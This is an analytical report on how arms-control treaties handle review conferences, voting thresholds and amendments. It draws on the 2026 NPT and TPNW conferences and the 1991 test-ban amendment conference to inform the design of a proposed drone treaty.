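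The decision is well drafted. The text, which America's Best History reprints, extends the treaty "as a majority exists" for doing so. States that disliked the extension could accept that statement without endorsing the outcome. In return, the conference adopted two further decisions, on principles for disarmament and on a stronger review process, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Those texts had no legal basis in Article X, and the parties have argued ever since about how far they are binding.

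### Eleven conferences on one treaty

The table lists what each NPT conference produced, apart from procedural reports.

| Year | Substantive result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration | Consensus on a text largely written by the president |
| 1980 | None | Disarmament, above all a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Final declaration | The text recorded both positions on a test ban |
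| 1990 | None | The test ban again |
| 1995 | Three decisions and a resolution, no agreed review | A majority for indefinite extension |
| 2000 | Final document | Thirteen practical steps on disarmament |
| 2005 | None | Long disputes over the agenda and earlier commitments |
| 2010 | Action plan, with a review on the president's responsibility | Sixty-four agreed actions |
| 2015 | None | The United States opposed plans for a conference on a Middle East zone |
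| 2022 | None | Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
| 2026 | None | No agreement on a paragraph about Iran, among other disputes |

Five of the treaty's eleven review conferences produced an agreed text of substance, if 1995 counts. Until 2015 there had been no consecutive failures, so a delegate could reasonably treat a failed conference as an isolated setback. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, points out that the treaty had never before had three failures in a row.

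International tension doesn't fully explain why some review conferences succeed and others fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the 1985 conference succeeded even though nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War height and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq a few years earlier. Washington and Moscow set their quarrels aside to protect a treaty that both wanted. The 1985 text also included a useful way to handle disagreement over the test ban. It recorded what most parties regretted, followed by the view of the states that disagreed, so nobody had to concede. Such a passage can't serve as an agreed reading, though.

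### The 2026 conference

The eleventh conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. By then, the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. On the first day, the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

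Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, tried to save time by circulating a draft on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022 delegates had seen no comparable draft until the final week. Viet's draft ran to 13 pages and had 91 operative paragraphs (the ones that contain commitments). He hoped the committees would refine it, but they responded with many amendments that restated national positions. All three committees ended their work on 15 May with procedural reports.

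Viet had circulated a first revision on 13 May, and a second followed before the last week. On Monday 18 May the full conference began going through it paragraph by paragraph. After two sessions it had not finished the preamble, which is the least contentious part. Elbahtimy notes that this method also prevented bargaining, because a state can't trade a concession on testing for one on inspections while the conference is discussing only one of them. On Tuesday the talks moved to closed sessions.

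The third revision, which Viet's staff sent out on the evening of 20 May, cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45. The previous version had called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for steps to reduce the risks from AI. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the third revision replaced that passage with only a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states, divided on much else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals.

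A final eight-page version appeared around midnight before the last day. It was the fifth text counting the first draft, though Viet spoke of four versions. It no longer included paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia had objected. Only one paragraph was still in brackets, which mark language that delegates have not agreed on. That paragraph ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

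Iran, like every non-nuclear party, was already bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the sentence added little to its legal obligations. Iran objected to being singled out. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it, and also complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Under consensus, a document that blames a party needs that party's agreement, which made this paragraph very hard to save. Russia had been in the same position in 2022.

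On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that he would not put the text forward. He told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus because there had been no consensus to block. Tabling the draft would have forced the objectors to oppose it in public, which Elbahtimy considers one of the strongest forms of pressure a president can apply. Viet preferred to stay neutral, and some delegations thanked him for not deepening the divisions, as Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) reports. But his choice meant that no state had to explain a formal refusal. Iran was probably not the only obstacle. South Korea and several European states were unhappy with the late deletions, and Chatham House thinks something else might have prevented agreement if Iran had not.

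The third revision had proposed that each nuclear-weapon state answer questions about its national report in a dedicated session, with the United Nations collecting the questions in advance. The final text reduced this to discussions in a "private plenary", for the next cycle only. In the closing meeting, the United States tried to save part of the text by proposing to adopt the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia rejected taking provisions out of the text, and China called the proposal a selective approach to a package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House also lists Iran among the opponents. Viet found no consensus on this proposal either.

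Opinions differ on how much this matters. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, correctly stressed that the treaty's obligations remain in force. After the 2022 failure, NTI argued that a consensus document is not the only measure of progress. Elbahtimy considers such reassurance misguided, because a treaty also depends on its members' continued political investment in it. His view is more convincing when it comes to keeping rules up to date. The NPT's parties last agreed on a substantive text in 2010 and will not hold another review conference until 2031, so they will have gone at least 21 years without recording a common position on any new technology.

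### The nuclear ban treaty's first review

The TPNW's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and agreed on a declaration. Its passage on AI resembles the one that the NPT conference dropped in May. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that the parties warned that putting AI and other new technologies into nuclear command, control and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

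None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. Nearly 150 states were represented, including the treaty's 75 parties, another 26 signatories and 46 observers, but none of them has its own nuclear command system. The declaration can guide how the parties interpret the treaty, but it creates no obligations for states outside the treaty.

This helps explain the agreement, since the parties were asking other governments to change while giving up nothing themselves. They found it harder to agree on measures they would have to pay for. They approved a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating an international trust fund. The declaration also rejects the whole idea of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, so the nuclear-armed states could hardly have signed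 it.

The NPT conference had the opposite problem. The treaty's members include five nuclear-weapon states, so a sentence on human control would have had the agreement of the governments that run most of the world's nuclear command systems, but they could also block it. Supporters of the sentence can still hope that the TPNW declaration will put outside pressure on those governments. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, credited the TPNW conference with influencing a new British inquiry into nuclear-test veterans and a wider French compensation law. The timing fits, but she offered no direct evidence, and paying compensation is a much smaller step for a government than changing how it controls its weapons.

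### Who tells the conference about new technology

Reviews of both the chemical and biological weapons treaties must take account of new science, but only the chemical treaty provides for a standing panel to advise on it. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of 25 experts appointed by the Director-General, meets between conferences and writes a report on science and technology for each review. Delegates therefore start from a common account of the science, though they may ignore the board's advice.

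The Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent mechanism for scientific advice, though its parties have spent years discussing one. A small support unit prepares background papers, and governments submit their own. The NPT has no scientific panel for its reviews either. Its parties can draw on the IAEA's knowledge of nuclear material, but the agency's inspectors do not study AI in military command systems. The TPNW's parties set up a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 members at their first meeting, in 2022, which gives states without weapons laboratories a cheap way to get technical advice.

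A standing panel costs money, though less than the budget of the OPCW, the largest example, suggests. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* put the OPCW's 2017 budget at €67.8 million and its authorised staff at about 459, but most of that pays for inspectors and administration. It is harder to decide who chooses the experts and when they may speak. If governments choose them, experts from rival states may repeat their diplomats' positions in technical language. If the panel can report only to a review conference, it must hold a finding from the first year for four more. The drone treaty could let its panel publish at any time and require the parties to discuss an urgent report at their next meeting of any kind.

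### How often to meet

A shorter interval between review conferences gives parties an earlier chance to decide, but it doesn't make them more likely to agree. After the pandemic delayed the NPT's 2020 conference to 2022, the parties shortened the next cycle to four years by removing the usual gap before the first preparatory meeting. The 2026 conference still failed. The wars over Ukraine and Iran would probably have done as much damage to a five-year cycle, so the failure is weak evidence against shorter intervals, though it suggests that timing was not the main obstacle.

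Meetings also cost money and take up officials' time. A full NPT cycle includes about ten weeks of meetings, six of them preparatory. By its last week the 2026 conference had accepted credentials from only 131 of the treaty's 191 parties, and a foreign ministry with two disarmament officials can't attend everything. The bill also caused a dispute in 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states pay 55 per cent of it, the United States wanted to change how the five divide that share, and China replied that the United States should pay the $420,000 it owed, according to the transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

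The Netherlands, speaking for 31 countries, proposed a compromise. The next conference would meet in 2030 after two preparatory sessions instead of three, and the second session would be held at least six months before the conference. The plan would have saved two weeks of meetings and a year of waiting, but it did not get the consensus it needed.

Annual meetings help most when they can make decisions. The chemical treaty's review conference of November 2018 ended without an agreed final report, but a year later the parties' annual conference still updated the treaty by adding the Novichoks to its schedules. The biological treaty's 2001 review conference broke down on the last day over an American proposal to end talks on a compliance protocol. When delegates resumed in 2002, they agreed to meet yearly. These meetings could discuss problems and promote common understanding, but decisions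 still had to wait for the next review conference.

Frequent decisions also have drawbacks. A government that loses an argument one year can reopen it the next, and rules that may change every year are hard to plan around. For the drone treaty, an annual meeting could reasonably decide on the list of models and questions of interpretation, leaving the limit of 100 to a five-yearly review that a majority could call early. The annual meeting would need its own voting rule to avoid the same deadlock.

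### Signs that a conference is failing

The 2026 conference gave several warnings, some of them a year ahead:

- The preparatory committee agreed only on dates and officers. In May 2025 it came close to a deal on reforming the review process, until disputes among nuclear-weapon states, including China, surfaced on the last day, as Arms Control Today's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (2025) reports.
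- Delegations fought over ceremonial posts in the first week. In 2005 the agenda itself had used up much of the conference.
- The main committees sent the president procedural reports instead of agreed language, which left a week to settle every dispute at once.
- Proposed amendments restated opening positions, and nobody offered to trade one point for another.
- Each late draft won over an objector by deleting a subject, until few delegations cared much about what was left.
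- The last text still named a party to an active conflict, and that party had a veto.

None of these signs is conclusive. Elbahtimy could see most of them by the Tuesday of the final week and still thought Viet had a decent chance, and agreement looked close on the last day. Closed meetings are a particularly poor guide because diplomats also meet privately when they are ready to make concessions.

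A president who sees early that a conference may fail can take decisions out of the package. On its last morning, the 2026 conference set the dates of the next cycle as a separate item, and that decision stood after the conference collapsed. The reform of the review process stayed in the main draft until the closing meeting, when moving it out looked like a manoeuvre. If it had been proposed separately earlier, it might still have failed, as it had in 2025, but its opponents would have had to object to the reform itself.

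## Setting the vote needed to adopt an amendment

Most review conferences cannot change a treaty's text themselves, so the drafter also has to decide how many parties must agree to an amendment. Treaties usually set one threshold for considering a proposal and another for adopting it.

The table compares eight treaties, three of which are new to this report. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans them everywhere but has not entered into force. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons.

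| Treaty | To have a proposal considered | To adopt it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One third of the parties | Majority of all parties, no negative vote | Any party |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Majority of the parties | Majority of all parties, no negative vote | Any party |
| NPT | One third of the parties | Majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board | Any of those states |
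| Partial test ban, 1963 | One third of the parties | Majority of all parties, including the three original ones | The United States, Russia or Britain |
| Mine-ban treaty | Majority of the parties | Two thirds of parties present and voting | More than a third of the votes cast |
| Cluster-munitions convention | Majority of the parties | Two thirds of parties present and voting | More than a third of the votes cast |
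| TPNW | Majority of the parties | Two thirds of all parties | More than a third of the parties |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Majority of the parties | Consensus if possible, otherwise three quarters of parties present and voting | More than a quarter of the votes cast |

### Vetoes for all, for a few, or for none

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment needs the support of "a majority of all States Parties with no State Party casting a negative vote". With 193 parties, that means at least 97 votes in favour and none against. This is harder to achieve than consensus, which requires only that no party object. If 97 parties abstain or are absent, the amendment fails even if no party opposes it.

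Article VIII of the NPT requires a majority of all parties (96 of 191) to approve an amendment, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal goes out. The board has 35 seats, nearly all held by NPT parties, so more than thirty governments can each block an amendment. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gives a veto only to its "Original Parties", the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and Britain.

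Naming the veto-holders prevents a small state from holding up everyone else, but the list can go out of date. France and China became nuclear powers and never joined the 1963 treaty, so its three veto-holders did not include every state that tested. The NPT partly avoids this problem because it also gives vetoes to parties on the IAEA board, whose membership changes from year to year.

No single party has a veto in the other four treaties. The TPNW requires "a positive vote of a majority of two thirds of the States Parties", according to *Draft treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons* (United Nations, 2017), which the negotiators adopted the next day. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort". *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2012) would have let a party propose an amendment at any time after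 entry into force. The final version made parties wait six years, until December 2020, and lets them consider amendments only every third year.

The threshold for getting a proposal considered tends to be low where the threshold for adopting it is very high. One third of the chemical treaty's parties, or 65, can force a conference if they notify the Director-General within 30 days. A state with a veto loses little by attending, and the others at least get a public hearing. Where a majority can adopt an amendment, drafters have usually required a majority to start the process too, which stops a dissatisfied third from reopening the text every year. In the TPNW, which has 75 parties, 38 must reply within 90 days that they want to consider the proposal, so a party that doesn't reply counts as opposed.

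### Counting absences and abstentions

Two thirds of all parties can be a much higher threshold than two thirds of those present and voting. Two thirds of the TPNW's 75 parties is 50, so 26 can block an amendment by not attending. If only 49 parties attend, they can't amend the treaty even if they all agree. Under the mine-ban treaty, which counts only parties present and voting, the same 49 would need 33 votes.

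If 128 states vote, a two-thirds majority requires 86 votes, so 43 states can block an amendment. A three-quarters majority requires 96, so 33 can block it. These figures assume that no state abstains. The chemical treaty's 2021 decision on aerosols passed with the support of 85 of 128 states only because the 33 abstentions did not count. If they had counted, the decision would have fallen one vote short of the 86 it needed.

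Attendance can have a similar effect. The 2026 NPT conference had 131 accredited delegations. A decision by two thirds of all 191 parties would have needed 128 votes, so any four of those delegations could have blocked it. If the rule had required two thirds of those present and voting, blocking a decision would have taken 44 delegations.

The case for counting all parties is that a poorly attended meeting should not change a treaty for everyone, especially when the absent governments are often the ones that can't afford the trip. A drafter can protect those governments with less risk of blocking amendments by combining two conditions. For a drone treaty with fifty parties, an amendment might need two thirds of the votes cast and at least 26 votes in favour. Absences would then make an amendment harder to pass, but a few could not prevent it.

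### The odds of unanimous agreement

A simple model shows why giving every party a veto becomes so restrictive as a treaty gains members. If each of *n* states objects independently with probability *p*, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 128 states and a 1 per cent chance of objection each, the chance of consensus is about 28 per cent. If each state's chance of objecting is 5 per cent, the chance of consensus falls to about one in 700. For an even chance of consensus, each state must be about 99.5 per cent likely not to object.

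Under a two-thirds rule, the same 128 states would adopt a proposal about 79 per cent of the time even if each had a 30 per cent chance of voting against it. Limiting the veto to a few states also makes adoption much more likely. If each state with a veto had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would avoid a veto about 86 per cent of the time with three such states, as in the 1963 treaty, and about 18 per cent of the time with 33, roughly the number in the NPT.

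Real objections aren't independent, though. Regional groups settle their positions before a meeting, and allies often follow the country that protects them. If all 128 states always acted together, a 1 per cent chance of objection would still allow consensus 99 per cent of the time. Sponsors also make consensus more likely by rewriting proposals to win over objectors. But a government may object to a change it could accept to get a concession on something else. And a state that would hesitate to block a decision alone can keep quiet while a larger one objects, so a single recorded objection may hide several others.

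The model also treats all states alike, which is a serious fault when a few of them own most of the weapons. Suppose one party to the drone treaty has half of the world's long-range armed drones and forty other parties have none. If the forty oppose a lower limit and lose the vote, the fleets still shrink. If the large power loses the vote and leaves, the treaty no longer covers half the drones, and its rivals will probably reconsider whether to stay.

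Nuclear testing was similarly concentrated. By the end of 1993, the United States and Britain had conducted 1,095 of some 2,000 nuclear tests, according to the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995). They were the two governments that opposed a complete test ban when the other parties tried to adopt one by amendment.

### The test-ban conference of 1991

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on how to check for them. Near the end, they were arguing over whether a nuclear power should accept three or seven foreign inspections on its territory. The three governments said in the preamble that they sought to end all tests for all time, but they were still testing underground twenty-five years later.

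In the mid-1980s Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, took an interest in the Partial Test Ban Treaty's amendment article, which Peace Magazine's *Bold New Conference for Test Ban by Amending Existing Treaty* calls an overlooked clause. An amendment adding underground tests would make the ban complete. If a majority of the parties ratified it, including the three original ones, it would bind all parties, even India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the NPT.

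Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia formally submitted the amendment on 5 August 1988, the treaty's 25th anniversary. To convene a conference, they then needed requests from a third of the parties, or 39 states. *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!* (Faille, 1989), a campaigner's account, reports that Tanzania and Papua New Guinea brought the total to 40 the following March. Togo had joined after its president received a letter from a nun in New York City.

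As the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to call the conference. The Soviet Union supported the amendment, but the United States and Britain could still argue about the arrangements. The three announced a two-week session in Geneva in January 1991 without consulting the other parties. William Epstein, who had represented the UN Secretary-General at the 1963 negotiations and favoured the amendment, reports this in Science for Peace's *A Total Nuclear Test Ban is the Best Way* (1990). The United States and Britain also wanted every participant to pay an equal share, so Togo would have paid as much as the United States. Schrag writes in *The Year of Skirmishes* that the formal invitations went out the day before a UN committee was due to vote on a resolution by the Mexican diplomat Miguel Marín Bosch.

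In December 1989 the General Assembly voted 127 to 2, with 22 abstentions, to move the conference to New York and share the costs on the usual UN scale. The resolution also called for a first session in June 1990, before that year's NPT review conference. The United States said it would attend only an organisational meeting before the review, and the parties held only a preparatory meeting that spring.

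The NPT conference then collapsed in September over the same subject. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that delegates had settled every other issue. The United States insisted on a paragraph that put a test ban at the distant end of a step-by-step process, and Mexico refused to accept it.

The amendment conference opened on 7 January 1991, with 100 of the 117 parties present and Ali Alatas of Indonesia presiding. The proposal consisted of a new article and two protocols. Most participants thought it was the quickest way to end testing. Its opponents replied that a simple amendment could not settle how to verify a ban on underground tests, and that the subject belonged in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. Epstein had already pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so any one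 of its forty members could stop the talks.

Verification was a real problem, but governments could also use it to hide a lack of political will, as Schmalberger (1991) notes in *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Britain had at least three more tests planned for its new Trident warhead, according to UNIDIR. When members of the House of Lords asked that June why Britain had voted no, the minister, the Earl of Caithness, said that Geneva was the better forum. Lord Kennet objected that the vote had been about whether to pursue a ban, not where. The minister agreed entirely and added that he wasn't sure he saw the point of the question (Hansard, 1991). Later that year, a British delegate told a UN committee more directly that Britain would still need to conduct some underground tests, according to the United Nations record.

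An amendment needed 59 votes, including those of all three original parties. Two of the three had promised to block the proposed amendment, so the sponsors did not put it to a vote. Instead, nine states proposed a decision that asked Alatas to consult the parties on verification and on possible sanctions against violators, and to resume the conference at an appropriate time. It passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mostly from Western states. The United States and Britain voted against it but could not block it, because their veto covered only amendments and this was a procedural decision.

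The table applies other treaties' rules to the same vote.

| Rule | Votes needed | Would 74 to 2 be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all parties, including the original three (the treaty's own rule) | 59, including all three | No |
| Majority of all parties, no negative vote | 59, none against | No |
| Two thirds of those present and voting | 51 | Yes |
| Three quarters of those present and voting | 57 | Yes |
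| Two thirds of all parties | 78 | No, four votes short |

Some of the 74 might have hesitated to vote for the amendment itself, so the comparison probably overstates its support. Still, a proposal with only two votes against it would have failed under three of the five rules. Under one of those three, it would have failed because of abstentions and absences, without any veto.

The conference never resumed, although the General Assembly was still discussing the possibility in 1994, according to the United Nations' *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1994). Alatas held his consultations, and the parties met informally on 10 August 1993. On the same day, the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a complete ban. India's veto of the text in Geneva, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Powers Vow to Surmount India's Veto of Test Ban*, bore out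 Epstein's warning about the forum. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, and it became the 1996 treaty.

The suspended conference may have given Alatas and his allies leverage in the years that followed, as UNIDIR argues, but events inside the nuclear powers seem to have mattered more. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 after mass protests in Kazakhstan, and France stopped in 1992, soon after its Green Party won almost 15 per cent of the vote in regional elections. Later that year, the US Congress added a nine-month testing moratorium to a spending bill over President Bush's objections. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too. The two vetoes protected American and British testing for less than two years after the conference.

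### Why states keep a veto

The best argument for consensus is that a treaty depends on the states with the weapons more than they depend on it. A government can accept stricter obligations at the start, and has less reason to leave later, if it knows that nobody can change them without its agreement. Epstein reported that the United States would have abandoned the NPT rather than accept a complete test ban as a condition of extending it. He wrote as an opponent of American policy, and the threat may have been a bluff, but the other parties could not safely ignore it.

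In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal predicted that states would want more individual control over decisions when they were unsure how an agreement would turn out. They expected states to accept less control as the number of members grew, because a large body can hardly act if every member has a veto. They also expected the states that contribute most to an agreement to have the most say in it.

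These predictions conflict in arms control. A worldwide weapons treaty has many members, which should favour voting, but its members are also very uncertain about future technology and about each other, which should favour vetoes. The NPT fits the third prediction quite well, since it gives vetoes to nuclear-weapon states and members of the IAEA's board. Uncertainty about technology is awkward for drafters because it makes both amendments and vetoes more valuable.

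In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos later examined a random sample of 234 agreements and found that their detailed provisions broadly matched the problems states were trying to solve. This suggests that most vetoes are deliberate. They may still be poor choices, because states may protect themselves at the expense of the treaty's purpose.

### Why states accept being outvoted

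Supporters of supermajorities argue that a veto also protects states that want to keep a treaty weak, or have broken it. The chemical treaty's parties faced this problem in June 2018, when they met in a special session to decide on a British proposal to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. Until then it had investigated only whether an attack had taken place. Syria, whose government was accused of such attacks, opposed the proposal along with Russia and Iran, according to Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018).

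The proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast, which came to 71. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, it passed by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. Under the rules for a formal amendment, any one of the 24 opponents could have blocked it, and the 82 votes in favor would have been 15 short of a majority of all parties. No party has left the treaty since, which is encouraging for supporters of voting, but the decision gave the OPCW a new task and did not require Russia to give up any weapons.

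The threat of a vote can also encourage compromise, as it probably did in the Novichok negotiations of 2019. The 2018 session is evidence against this, because the conference voted down all five changes that opponents proposed to the British draft. Burundi then withdrew a competing draft. A majority that is sure of its votes has little need to compromise, so the threat probably works best when neither side can count on winning.

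States that are outvoted on an amendment may not comply with it. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008), the American law professor Laurence Helfer explains that a treaty binding only the states that agree to it will leave out some whose cooperation matters, while a rule imposed without consent covers more states but leaves those that objected with less reason to obey. Helfer argues that this trade-off disappears for problems in which each state does best by complying once the rule is in place. For other problems, the incentive to break the rule is as strong as before.

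An arms limit usually belongs to the difficult group, because a government that cuts its missiles while a rival keeps its own may end up worse off. Inspections reduce that risk by showing whether the rival has complied. A supermajority rule is therefore easier to defend for amendments that improve inspections than for those that lower limits, although a state with something to hide may resist both.

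### How often parties have amended these treaties

States have hardly ever used these voting rules. Neither the parties to the chemical weapons treaty nor those to the NPT have ever held an amendment conference. The 1996 test ban has never entered into force, so states haven't been able to use its amendment clause. The 1963 treaty's clause led to one conference, in 1991. Vetoes are probably not the only reason, since the parties to the mine-ban, cluster-munitions and nuclear ban treaties don't seem to have adopted any amendments either, although no single state could have stopped them.

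These three treaties are a poor test of supermajorities because each bans a whole class of weapon, which leaves few numbers or technical limits to update, and because most states with large stocks of the weapon never joined. The chemical weapons treaty is a poor test of vetoes because its parties have seldom needed an amendment. They can change its lists through the annex procedure and settle other matters by ordinary decision. Governments also don't usually propose amendments they expect to fail, though the sponsors in 1991 did so for the publicity and the pressure.

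Two agreements from neighbouring fields better support the case for voting. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material lets two thirds of its parties adopt an amendment, and in 2005 they agreed on a substantial one by consensus. The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, but by most accounts they have always done so without voting. In both cases, the possibility of a vote may have discouraged lone objectors, or the parties may have mostly wanted the same thing. The record doesn't show which mattered more.

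The record is just as ambiguous about whether vetoes keep powerful states in a treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia all stayed in the 1963 treaty, as defenders of vetoes would expect. But Russia also stayed in the chemical treaty after losing the votes of 2018 and 2021. No arms-control treaty has let other states vote to reduce a major military power's arsenal, so there is no evidence of how such a power would behave afterward.

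For the drone treaty, a drafter could try to protect large military powers as a group without giving each of them a veto. An amendment might need two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of those that had declared more than fifty armed drones when the proposal was circulated. With eight such states, five would have to agree, so no single one could block a change, but any four could. The ozone treaty began with a related rule, under which the two thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990, its parties replaced this with the double majority of developing and other countries. In arms control, such a rule has the weakness of rewarding states for having weapons, since a government with 49 drones might buy two more to gain influence.

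## Deciding which states an amendment binds, and when

After the parties vote to adopt an amendment, it binds nobody until enough governments ratify it, and some may first need their parliament's approval. The treaty's drafters therefore have to decide how many ratifications bring an amendment into force, and whether it then binds the parties that have not ratified it.

### Four designs

| Treaties | When an amendment takes effect | Which states it binds |
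|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, mine-ban treaty, TPNW | Once a majority of the parties has ratified | Only those that ratify |
| NPT | Once a majority has ratified, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board | Only those that ratify |
| IAEA statute | Once two thirds of the members have accepted | Every member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Once every party that voted for it has ratified | Every party |

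In the first design, the majority requirement protects states that accept an amendment early, because their new obligations don't begin until about half of the other parties have accepted it too. After that, the amendment binds each remaining state only if and when that state accepts it.

Under the NPT, the governments that can block an amendment's adoption can also block its entry into force by not ratifying it. A government may vote for an amendment in good faith and then fail to win approval at home, and no number of other ratifications can replace the missing one. The list of IAEA board members with this power is fixed for each proposal, but the board may grow. According to a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office, a pending amendment to the agency's statute would enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, which could give up to eight more governments the power to block future NPT amendments.

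The IAEA's statute has no such veto. Its amendments "come into force for all members" once two thirds have accepted them, according to the text reprinted in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). The agency has about 180 members, so 120 acceptances would bind the other 60. A member that objects to an amendment may withdraw, which is why the statute covers amendments and withdrawals in the same article. Under a law Congress passed in 1957, US participation in the agency ends if the Senate votes against an amendment that the other members have adopted.

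The chemical treaty has the most unusual rule of the four: an amendment that passes binds all 193 parties thirty days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. This includes states that abstained or stayed away, whose parliaments may never have discussed the amendment. A state that votes yes can therefore delay the amendment indefinitely by not ratifying it, but a state that abstains can't affect whether it takes effect after the vote.

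Under this rule, an amendment can become less likely to take effect as more states vote for it. If each supporter independently has a 99 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, an amendment passed with 97 votes in favour, the minimum needed, and 96 abstentions has a 38 per cent chance of taking effect in that time. With all 193 parties in favour, the chance falls to 14 per cent. In practice, broad support would probably make each ratification more likely, so the real difference should be smaller. The 1996 test-ban treaty has the same rule.

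### Seventy-five parties and two texts

The nuclear ban treaty, which has 75 parties, shows how opt-in amendments affect relations between states. The text that the United Nations circulated in July 2017 requires a party that has never had nuclear weapons to keep at least the IAEA safeguards it had when it joined. Suppose an amendment would also require such a party to admit inspectors to places it has not declared, and fifty parties vote for it, the minimum needed.

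The amendment takes effect 90 days after the 38th ratification, but only for those 38 states. Up to 37 parties remain bound by the old text, and some of them may have voted for the amendment. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, relations between any two states are governed by the version both have accepted.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Text that applies between them |
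|---|---|---|
| Two states that ratified | 703 | Amended |
| One that ratified and one that did not | 1,406 | Original |
| Two states that did not ratify | 666 | Original |

The amendment therefore governs only about a quarter of the 2,775 pairs of parties on the day it enters into force. If *r* of *N* parties have ratified, the share of pairs under the amended text is *r*(*r* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)], or roughly the square of the share of parties that have ratified. The amended text covers at least half of the pairs only once 54 of the 75 parties have ratified.

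For inspections, the result is less serious than these figures suggest. A state that has ratified the amendment can't require a holdout to admit inspectors to an undeclared site, and the holdout can't object if the ratifying state turns them away. But the ratifying state still has an obligation to 37 other parties to admit the inspectors, and all parties, including the holdouts, can rely on the findings of a single inspection.

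The nuclear ban treaty requires amendments to be ratified by a majority of the parties "at the time of adoption", so the target stays at 38 even if membership grows to a hundred while governments are ratifying. It's unclear whether a ratification from a state that joined after the vote counts towards the 38, and a drafter who borrows the clause should add a few words to settle this.

### How long ratification takes

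The table gives the delays for five amendments, one of them from climate law. The first dates come from the depositary's page for the amended mines protocol, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The scope amendment, which extended the CCW to wars within a single country, came out of the December 2001 conference described in Kaye and Solomon's *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017).

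| Amendment | Adopted | Ratifications needed | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on mines | 3 May 1996 | 20 | 3 December 1998 | 2 years 7 months |
| CCW scope | 21 December 2001 | 20 | 18 May 2004 | 2 years 5 months |
| Protection of nuclear material | 8 July 2005 | Two thirds of the parties | 8 May 2016 | 10 years 10 months |
| IAEA statute, Article VI (the board) | 1 October 1999 | Two thirds of the members | Not in force | Over 27 years so far |
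| Kyoto Protocol, Annex B | 17 November 2006 | Three quarters of the parties | Not in force | About 20 years so far |

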